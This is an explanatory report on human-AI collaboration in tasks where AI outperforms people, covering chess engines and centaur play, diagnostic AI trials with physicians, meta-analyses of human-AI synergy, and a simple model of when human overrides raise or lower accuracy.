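# Human-AI collaboration where AI outperforms people: why people keep taking part and where oversight is required

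## What it means for an AI to be better than people at a task

In human-AI collaboration, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems work together on a task, such as choosing a chess move or diagnosing a patient. The AI is now better than people at some of these tasks, and chess was among the first. Chess engines, which are programs that play or analyse the game, had definitively passed the best human players by 2005, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). The engines kept improving. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that AlphaZero, a program built by his company DeepMind, learned chess within hours from the rules alone and then beat the best specialised engines of its day.

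People kept playing chess in growing numbers, with more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, by McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's count. They also kept watching each other play. On 24 November 2026, two 20-year-olds, the champion D. Gukesh of India and his challenger Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, began a world title match of up to 14 games near Geneva, according to ETV Bharat's *Gukesh Vs Sindarov World Chess Championship Live Streaming* (2026). The official broadcast combined expert human commentators with an AI move predictor and running estimates of each side's winning chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). In Mumbai, about a hundred fans gathered to hear grandmasters talk through the games. Such evenings cost about 500 rupees, according to The New Indian Express' *The rise of chess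 watchalongs*. Players also train with engines such as Fritz, which ChessBase sells as a personal coach for beginners and tournament players.

### Task, job and values

Superhuman performance means scoring above the best people on a stated measure of a stated task. A system that meets this definition may no longer do so if the task, the measure or the people in the comparison change. Someone who says an AI "is better than people" may mean that it scores higher on a measured task, that it would do the whole job better, or that its decisions turn out better by the values of the people they affect. The definition covers only the first of these claims. The difference between them matters a great deal in medicine but rarely in chess, where the players want to win and the engine is built to win.

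In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's language model o1 the records of 79 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) each wrote differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that could explain a patient's state. They wrote one for the patient's arrival, one for the first examination by an emergency doctor, and one for admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians scored the lists from zero to five without knowing their source. At arrival, when the records held the least information, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 65.8% of patients, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians. At admission, the figures were 79.7% against 75.9% and 68.4%, so o1's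 lead over the better physician was three patients.

That is good evidence for the claim about the task, but it doesn't justify the word "superhuman" in the title, because nobody showed that the two experienced physicians were the best. Brodeur and colleagues also describe the model's performance as superhuman in every experiment, but on one set of six older diagnostic cases its lead over physicians with conventional resources fell just short of statistical significance. The version of the study that *Science* published at the end of April 2026 has 76 emergency cases, and the model again matched or exceeded the physicians at each stage, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. Since o1 dates from 2024, the scores probably understate what current models can do on this task.

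It does not follow that o1 would do an emergency doctor's job better. The model read only text, and Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the study, told Harvard Magazine that doctors must also listen to the patient, look at X-rays and read heart traces. Brodeur and colleagues concede that emergency decisions often depend less on diagnostic accuracy than on who needs care first, where to send the patient and what to do at once. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, similarly objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that giving a blinded second opinion is different from making decisions in real time or managing a patient. Adam Rodman, another senior author, thought it unlikely that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world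 test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026).

The choice of measure can also determine the result in advance. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a study of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki, the best of seven language models assigned the same level of urgency as the physicians in 61.7% of cases. The study treated the physicians' level as correct, so every disagreement counted against the model, even if the physician was wrong, and no model could have outperformed the physicians. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found that differential diagnosis was their weakest step. This is consistent with the Boston result, because a model can outperform doctors even at its weakest step.

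Even if an AI did the whole job with fewer errors, the question of values would remain, because errors differ in kind. A diagnostic aid can recommend a needless procedure or miss a serious condition, and patients weigh these risks differently, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Suppose an aid screens 1,000 people. At one setting it misses 2 tumours and sends 60 healthy people for a biopsy, and at another it misses 6 tumours and sends 10 healthy people. The second setting makes far fewer errors, 16 against 62. But a patient who considers a missed tumour 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy would prefer the first, which scores 100 (2 × 20 + 60) against 130 for the second (6 × 20 + 10). The settings are equally bad for a patient who considers a missed tumour 12.5 times as bad, and accuracy data cannot settle whether a patient ought to use a higher or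 lower number. Peter Brodeur, the study's first author, warned that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that may do more harm than good, according to Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians in the ER*.

### Joint performance and control

There are two sensible baselines for judging a person working with an AI, and the team can beat one but not the other. Human augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than alone. Human-AI synergy means that the two together do better than either does alone. If H, A and T are the scores of the human, the AI and the team, augmentation is T − H and synergy is T minus the larger of H and A. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews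 and classifying photographs of birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

AI helped people detect fake hotel reviews much better, but the AI alone did better still. The result was different in the bird task, where people were better than the AI to begin with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* that the hotel result is typical of the 420 papers they cover. On average, they find augmentation, meaning that people with AI do better than people alone, but not synergy, which would require the combination to do better than either people or AI alone.

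How well a person and an AI perform together is separate from how much control the person has. With a human in the loop, a person must act or approve before each decision takes effect, as when a doctor signs every prescription that the software proposes. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as a doctor might when monitoring the routine tests that a program orders. Angelo writes that an AI system in Utah already prescribes medicine without a physician in the loop.

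Human oversight means monitoring a system with the ability and authority to disregard, reverse or stop it. This requires more than being in the loop. A doctor who must approve each output but lacks the time to question it or the authority to refuse it is in the loop but does not oversee the system. An override is a single use of oversight authority, in which the person replaces the AI's answer with a different one.

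People overseeing an AI do harm when they override a right answer or accept a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after relying on automation, and it can leave someone formally in charge of a system whose mistakes they can no longer recognise. Angelo mentions a study from December 2025 in which 67% of the physicians who had first advised against treating a patient changed their minds after an AI suggested the opposite. Without knowing how often the AI was right, we can't tell whether those physicians showed automation bias or good judgement.

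### Why people remain

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg expect people to stop doing some tasks, such as solving large systems of equations, once algorithms do them better. They argue that people will keep taking part in other fields for one of three reasons: a long transitional period in which people and algorithms collaborate, regulations that require human oversight of important decisions, or enjoyment. Success is measured differently in each case.

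The transitional period, in its strict sense, is the time during which a person and an AI together still outperform the AI alone. This means the team's score, T, must be greater than the AI's score, A, on accuracy or whatever else the task measures. The bird-watchers meet this condition, but the hotel-review readers fall short by four points, so accuracy is no longer a reason to include them.

Where a law requires human oversight, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems, the test of accountability is whether someone understood the decision well enough to change it, had the authority to do so, and answers for the outcome. A person and an AI who together score below the AI alone may pass this test, in which case the legislator has accepted the lower accuracy, knowingly or not. A reviewer who accepts everything a stronger AI proposes matches the AI's accuracy but provides no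 oversight. In medicine, Angelo reports that Rodman said no formal framework for accountability exists for AI diagnoses.

When someone takes part for enjoyment, the test of an AI is that person's own experience. A chess player who was given the best moves by an engine would play better chess but lose the reason for playing. Lichess, a free site where people play over a million games a day, puts considerable effort into removing players who cheat. A player may want an engine as a good opponent or as a source of explanations after the game, and the number of games it wins doesn't measure how good it is for either purpose.

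The classification is useful but incomplete. Manrai told Harvard Magazine that people want other people to guide them through life-or-death decisions. This wish comes from patients, who neither operate nor supervise the AI, and it could persist however much more accurate the AI became, even where no law required a human doctor. It fits best under accountability, because patients want someone they can ask for reasons, but it is also partly about experience.

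A stronger AI is not automatically a better partner. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that algorithms approach problems so differently from people that people may find them hard to learn from or even dangerous to follow. A skill-compatible AI is a strong AI that acts in ways that let a weaker partner continue the task well.

### Where AI leads in late 2026

Board games are still the clearest case. Hassabis recalls that more than 200 million people watched DeepMind's AlphaGo play the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero went on to master Go, chess and shogi with one method. Outside games, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI outperforms documented expert baselines on a growing set of bounded tasks whose answers others can check. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists with doctorates scored 65% in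 late 2023 and the best model scored 39%, but within about a year the leading models had passed the experts. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, on new problems and within the human time limit. Human contestants also reach this gold-medal score, so the result alone shows only that the model matched the best students. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite, rates the leading models as equal to or better than people at competition mathematics, doctoral-level science questions and reasoning that combines text and images.

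Diagnosis from written records is another such task, with a caveat about how researchers choose the people they compare AI with. In one preprint from a group with ties to Microsoft, an AI system solved 80 to 85.5% of 304 published cases on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were extreme, and the physicians were generalists whom the experimenters had barred from using search engines or asking colleagues. Margondai and colleagues discount the result for these reasons, and note that most such striking claims come from the companies that make the systems.

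People keep a clear lead in physical work. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the same AI Index. People also learn from much less data. A child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Margondai and colleagues add three more human advantages, which are reliability over long jobs, handling unfamiliar problems, and knowing when one is wrong. Most of the evidence for these three comes from tests of models from 2025 or earlier, so it cannot establish where the models of late 2026 fall short. Margondai and colleagues themselves caution that several such gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing their survey.

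People contribute by setting goals, and this contribution does not depend on any of these scores. Margondai and colleagues distinguish setting goals, which includes deciding what counts as success, from the skill of checking an output. For example, a patient who weighs a missed tumour against a needless biopsy supplies the standard by which anyone would judge the diagnosis. An AI can at most estimate that standard, even though it may well come to check diagnoses better than a doctor does.

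## What happens to accuracy when people can overrule a better AI

Someone who can overrule an AI can correct its mistakes, but can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that could be wrongly overruled, so even a careful person can lower a good system's accuracy.

### When an override helps

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and is right with probability a. A person sees each answer and may replace it with the opposite one. The person overrules a share s of the AI's errors and a share f of its correct answers. With only two possible answers, overruling an error always gives a right answer, and overruling a right answer always gives an error. The team is right when the AI is right and the person leaves its answer alone, or when the AI is wrong and the person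 overrules it. Its accuracy is

T = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)s.

The AI alone scores a, so the person changes accuracy by T − a = (1 − a)s − af. This is positive only when

s/f > a/(1 − a).

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to overrule an error than a correct answer. The right side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each error.

If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a person overrules 30 of its 100 errors and 50 of its correct answers, the team gets 900 − 50 + 30 = 880 right, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. This person has some skill, because they overrule 30% of the errors and only 5.6% of the correct answers, a ratio of 5.4. But the AI gives nine correct answers for every error, so the ratio would have to exceed 9 for overruling to raise accuracy.

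The table shows how the requirement grows for a person who always catches 30% of the errors.

| AI accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Ratio s/f to exceed | Correct answers the person can overrule before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 15 of 950 (1.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 3 of 990 (0.3%) |

The table probably overestimates the person, because it assumes that they catch the same share of errors, s, however good the AI becomes. If the obvious errors disappear first, s will fall as the AI improves.

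On a yes-or-no task, the condition simplifies: overrides help if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI. In the example, they were right in 30 of 80. A person who is much worse than the AI overall could still improve on it if they overruled it rarely and for good reasons. The condition is harder to meet when a question has more than two possible answers, because a person can correctly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one. Only the errors that the person replaces with the right answer count towards s.

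Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report a case at the upper end of this table in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of short factual questions correctly, which implies a required ratio of about 58. They left the set out of their experiments on combining human and AI answers because it offered too little room for improvement. A formal model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise implies that bypassing the person becomes better once the AI is strong enough.

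### The experiments up to 2023

The broadest evidence on whether people meet this condition comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only studies that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which left 74 papers with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so nearly all the data concern people who could overrule an AI.

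To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores, divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. They compared each human-AI team with people alone and with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
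| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last row applies to anyone who works with a superhuman system. In these experiments, AI help improved people's scores by more than average (0.74), but the teams still did worse than the AI alone.

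We would expect part of this loss from the override condition, since a better AI requires a higher ratio. But the AI's accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the experiment on hotel reviews and bird photographs had different results for the two tasks even though the AI was right 73% of the time in both, which made the required ratio 2.7 in both. The bird-watchers and the AI together reached 90%, so people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. The readers of hotel reviews lowered the AI's score to 69%, which is about what they would have achieved by overruling it at random in one case out of eleven.

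Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Working alone, the bird-watchers beat the AI, while the hotel readers did barely better than chance. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. It fits the comparison well, because both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants. But it remains a hypothesis, since nobody varied people's skill while holding the task constant. If it is right, people working with superhuman systems would be least able to spot errors in the tasks where the AI is furthest ahead of them.

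Team performance also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not significantly different from zero.

The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so the averages mostly describe older systems and don't show how far today's models would outperform a given group of people. The results also varied widely between experiments, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped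 people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy. The analysis included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, so it left out work that they can do only together.

### Why explanations and confidence scores made little difference

In the meta-analysis, teams performed about as well whether or not the AI gave its reasons or stated how sure it was, with no significant difference from either feature. Many designers had hoped these features would help people overrule an AI more wisely. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give them less attention.

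An explanation that makes people trust an AI more can change their behaviour without changing accuracy. They overrule fewer of its right answers, which raises accuracy, but also fewer of its errors, which lowers it, and the two effects can be about equal. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found this pattern with an AI that was right in two thirds of cases. When the AI also showed the outcome it predicted, people followed more of its correct recommendations but seemed to overrule fewer of its wrong ones. They overruled 29.1% of the errors and 16.2% of the right answers, a ratio of 1.8. Because right answers were twice as common as errors, they needed a ratio of 2 to match the AI's accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly across the three versions of the experiment, and in each it was within about a percentage point of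 the AI's own.

Explanations can help more when people can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, on visual puzzles, an explanation made people more confident but not more accurate. On questions from the American law school admission test, explanations written by a language model led people to agree most often with right answers and to recover most often from wrong ones. An average over many tasks would hide this difference. A plausible reason for it is that readers can test a written argument against the question's text, while a description of a visual pattern gives them less to check.

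The information an AI shows people may matter as much as whether it explains itself. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some displays helped people most when the AI was right but harmed them most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing people the search results and evidence without the AI's verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

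A confidence score helps a person decide when to overrule the AI only if it is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For each 0.1 increase in AUC, the team's accuracy relative to the better of its two members was about two percentage points higher. The meta-analysis recorded only whether a study displayed the AI's confidence, so it averaged informative scores with uninformative ones.

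Current language models do not reliably provide informative confidence scores. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on eight sets of questions, which covered reading long texts, checking facts, specialist knowledge and detecting deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer among the people was correct on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between the two answers would have reached 77.8%. Choosing by confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

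The researchers also gave people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. About two thirds of the gain came from questions where the model was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the model was wrong. So people scored slightly higher than the AI, but there is little evidence that they got better at catching its mistakes. The participants were not specialists, and GPT-5-mini is a small model, so neither figure shows what experts could do with a leading system.

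### Whether people would do better with feedback

People can learn when to overrule an AI only if they find out who was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026; first posted December 2025, revised August 2026) argue in their reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, that the meta-analysis is too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people no chance to find out. In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with outcome feedback, where people learn the correct answer after deciding.

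Berger and colleagues sorted the 370 effect sizes by whether people received feedback and whether they saw explanations. The estimate for synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with estimates of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the results how far to trust them. This would also account for why explanations seemed useless in the original analysis, where 148 effect sizes came from conditions with explanations but no feedback and only 24 from conditions with both.

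The evidence is only suggestive. The interval for explanations with feedback runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so it does not rule out a small loss. No study in the collection gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding each of the original study characteristics to the analysis one at a time. The effects kept the same direction, but this check can't replace an experiment.

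In three datasets that recorded each decision, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time, as long as they had informative signals. This raises accuracy mainly by reducing f, the share of the AI's right answers that people overrule. Someone who learned only to agree more would end up accepting every answer and match the AI's accuracy. To do better than the AI, they must also learn to recognise its errors, which is hard when an AI is right 99% of the time, because they would see on average one error in a hundred cases. Late or missing feedback makes this harder still in many professions. For example, a doctor may learn the true diagnosis months later or not at all.

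### Doctors with diagnostic AI

Medicine has the most detailed recent trials. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports an adjusted difference of two percentage points between the groups, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not establish whether GPT-4 helped or hurt. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, but this comparison was exploratory. In a separate trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, using GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

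One possible explanation was that the physicians did not know how to get good answers from the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, pointed out where it disagreed with the clinician's, and commented on both. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own.

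In a third trial, physicians saw the AI's sources as well as its answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA, with passages from the guidelines and textbooks it had consulted. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

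| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row make sense. AI clearly helped the doctors in the two newer trials, and the AI alone has the highest score in all three rows. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI's score and those of the assisted clinicians, but they estimated the AI's score from only 30 responses, too few to show that the scores were equal. Their abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, while the results section gives 87%.

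The counts from the skin study allow a test of the override condition on real decisions. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions and wrong in 92, so the required ratio was 7. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34%), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). Their ratio was 3.2, so they finished with 608 right answers, 36 fewer than if they had accepted all of CORA's answers.

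Most of that loss came from physicians who started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one, which happened in 61 of the 67 cases. They made the opposite mistake, giving up a right answer when CORA was wrong, only 17 times. Warning physicians to be more sceptical of the AI might have prevented some of those 17 mistakes, but it could easily have added to the 61. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found a similar reluctance among other physicians. Those whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it after the AI's advice in only 35% to 47% of cases, though the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases they did not correct.

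Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought a cited passage supported it. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they saw support and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 35% of cases if they saw support and 92% if they did not, though these two figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions. The physicians rated the support themselves, so the study cannot show that the citations changed their minds.

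The counts do not justify having doctors overrule the AI whenever its sources fail to support its answer. Among the cases where physicians saw no support and ended up disagreeing with CORA, the reported rates imply that CORA was right in 35 and the physician in 23. In the remaining disagreements both were wrong, which does not affect the comparison. Physicians were therefore right less than half the time, even in the conditions that looked most favourable to overruling the AI. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. With GPT-5, the same system scored 93% on a wider set of questions, which would raise the required ratio from 7 to about 13.

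We also can't tell from the trial exactly how much CORA helped, because every physician answered alone first and then looked at the question again, and some would have corrected themselves without any AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which analyses 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays from 324 patients, identifies the same problem in one of its three experimental designs, where radiologists received AI help during a second review of the same 50 cases. Its other designs separate the sessions or use different patients. This problem affects the estimate of how much CORA helped, but it does not explain why the physicians did worse than CORA, since a second look could only have helped them.

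Real consultations rarely have one right answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. The 2026 version includes a trial in which 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six patients, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and the score penalised harmful actions and omissions. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

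The physicians often left out good advice from GPT-5.4, which in a plan with many parts is equivalent to overruling a right answer. Some barely used the AI, and those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. So the physicians did contribute something that the AI had missed. But the calculation does not show that the combined plans would beat GPT-5.4 with better instructions, because the model had received only one or two messages from a busy doctor. The scoring may also favour AI. Eight language models proposed the possible actions before the specialists rated them, so a useful idea that no model had suggested might have earned no credit.

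### When some errors matter more than others

All of these results weight every error equally. A reviewer of the meta-analysis objected in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they worry about rare failures, which barely affect an average score. The reviewer pointed out that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published paper that it may be worth including people who reduce rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

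The override condition can take this into account. Suppose that each AI error the person corrects would have done c times as much harm as each error the person introduces. Overrides then reduce total harm when

s/f > a/(1 − a) × 1/c.

In the example with 1,000 cases, the person corrected 30 errors and introduced 50. This lowered accuracy but reduced harm if c is greater than 50/30, or about 1.7. That threshold is low if the corrected errors are missed tumours and the introduced ones are needless biopsies. If the AI improves to 99% accuracy and the person still overrules 30% of its errors and 5.6% of its correct answers, they correct 3 errors and introduce 55, so c must exceed 18 for them to reduce harm.

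The reviewer's argument holds only if people catch the harmful errors, and evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt that they will. Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' advice were omissions, such as failing to recommend a vital test. A doctor who checks only the AI's recommendations will not find these errors, because they can notice a missing test only if they think of it themselves.

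## How long a human and a machine together beat the machine alone

Chess offers the longest record of a transitional period. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov then proposed what he called advanced chess, in which people and computers would be partners. He played the first such match in June 1998 in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game. In four of the six games, each used a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and in the other two they consulted a database of past games instead. The match ended 3–3.

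The player formed a plan and entered moves that might carry it out, and the computer checked those moves for tactical mistakes. If the computer rated two moves as equal, the player chose between them. People later called such teams centaurs.

### What people contributed to chess teams

A series of online "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008, with 132,000 euros in prizes, let entrants use any engines, databases and human help they liked. Two American amateurs won the first, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov generalized from this in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, arguing that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

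One tournament is weak evidence for this, because any winner's process looks good afterwards. An entry built around Hydra, a dedicated chess machine, won the second tournament, which suggests that computing power could matter just as much. Repeat winners are better evidence of skill. Vasik Rajlich won two of the eight tournaments, and Eros Riccio won the last one and later topped a ranking of freestyle players. But Rajlich wrote one of the leading engines of the time, so he may have had the best software.

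People contributed to these teams in at least three ways, and each lost value for a different reason. The most important, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, was choosing which engine to trust when several gave conflicting advice. This helped while engines had different weaknesses that an experienced user could learn, but stopped helping once the engines were strong enough. Choosing became useful again when developers introduced engines that worked on quite different principles, but by then a program could do the choosing. Researchers at DeepMind combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

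People also guided the choice of opening. An engine calculates a limited number of moves ahead, but an opening choice may matter much later, so a player with a good memory for past games could lead the team into positions that engines misjudged. AlphaZero weakened this advantage by working out most of opening theory on its own in less than a day. In 2017, Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* concluded that the human now added "absolutely nothing" to a chess team. The evidence didn't establish that, because AlphaZero had beaten another engine, and neither side had a human partner.

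Finally, people chose which positions the engine should analyze longest. An engine searches deeper when it runs longer on one position, so a player could get better analysis by picking the few lines that deserved hours of it. This helped less as engines became faster and better. In *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, on a computer chess forum, Tomas described old discussions in which players spent dozens of hours trying to prove a win with an engine such as Fritz 10, and said that the much later Stockfish 15 quickly refuted their analysis. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates how a useful human contribution can become worthless after a few engine generations.

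By 2017, chess engines playing alone had caught up with human-machine teams at freestyle chess. In a tournament that year with $20,000 in prizes, an engine finished first and the best human-machine team came third.

### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

If people still add anything to an engine's play, it should be easiest to see in correspondence chess, where they have the most time to think because opponents send each other moves over days or weeks. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so its leading players now compete as human-machine teams.

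Wins have become rare at the top level. The table gives the champion's record in four world championship finals. The first three rows come from ICCF's *World Championship 08 Final*, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. The fourth comes from The Spectator's report on Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final.

| Final | Years | Games played by the champion | Wins | Share won |
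|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 1975–1980 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 24th | from 2009 | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 16 | 2 | 13% |

The 8th final took place before strong engines existed. A champion's wins are a crude measure because they depend on the weakest opponents in the field, but the full results show the same pattern. In the 29th final, only 13 of 136 games had a winner, and ten of the 17 players lost no games. In the 32nd, 17 of 136 games had a winner, according to a forum user's count in *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, but one player lost 13 of those 17. Another user, in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, ran a couple of his losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so he probably did not lose them because of bad moves. Without his games, 4 of 120 had a winner.

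The 33rd final, which ended in 2025, produced ten joint champions. While it was under way, a user in the Lichess thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no decisive games. That count was not final, because ICCF records at least one win for White. Draws are now the norm below the top level too. According to ICCF, the leaders of a semifinal that began in September 2024 scored 6.5 points from 12 games, with only one more win than losses.

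One explanation for the draws is that people no longer add anything to their engines. Another is that chess is a draw with good play, so a person can't change the result once both sides play well enough. The federation's tables don't show which explanation is right, because they compare teams with other teams and include no engine known to be playing alone. The games would be equally close whether every person added the same amount or nothing at all.

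Engine testers face the same difficulty. Posters in the Lichess thread explain that two top engines draw nearly every game from the normal starting position. Testers therefore use positions in which one side has an advantage worth about a pawn, close to the boundary between a win and a draw. Each engine plays both sides, so the better one can outscore the other by winning with the advantage and drawing without it. The same method could measure what a person adds, if a team played such positions against its own engine with equal hardware and thinking time.

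The few decisive games are poor evidence of what people contribute, because some seem to have been decided by human error. One poster in the thread cited a loss in an ICCF qualifying event as proof that teams, and therefore engines, could still improve. Another poster checked the game and found that the loser had played a move that even a weak engine immediately rated as losing the equivalent of six pawns. The player had either overruled the engine or entered the wrong move. The Spectator attributes one of Edwards's two wins in the 32nd final to what must have been an opponent's clerical error.

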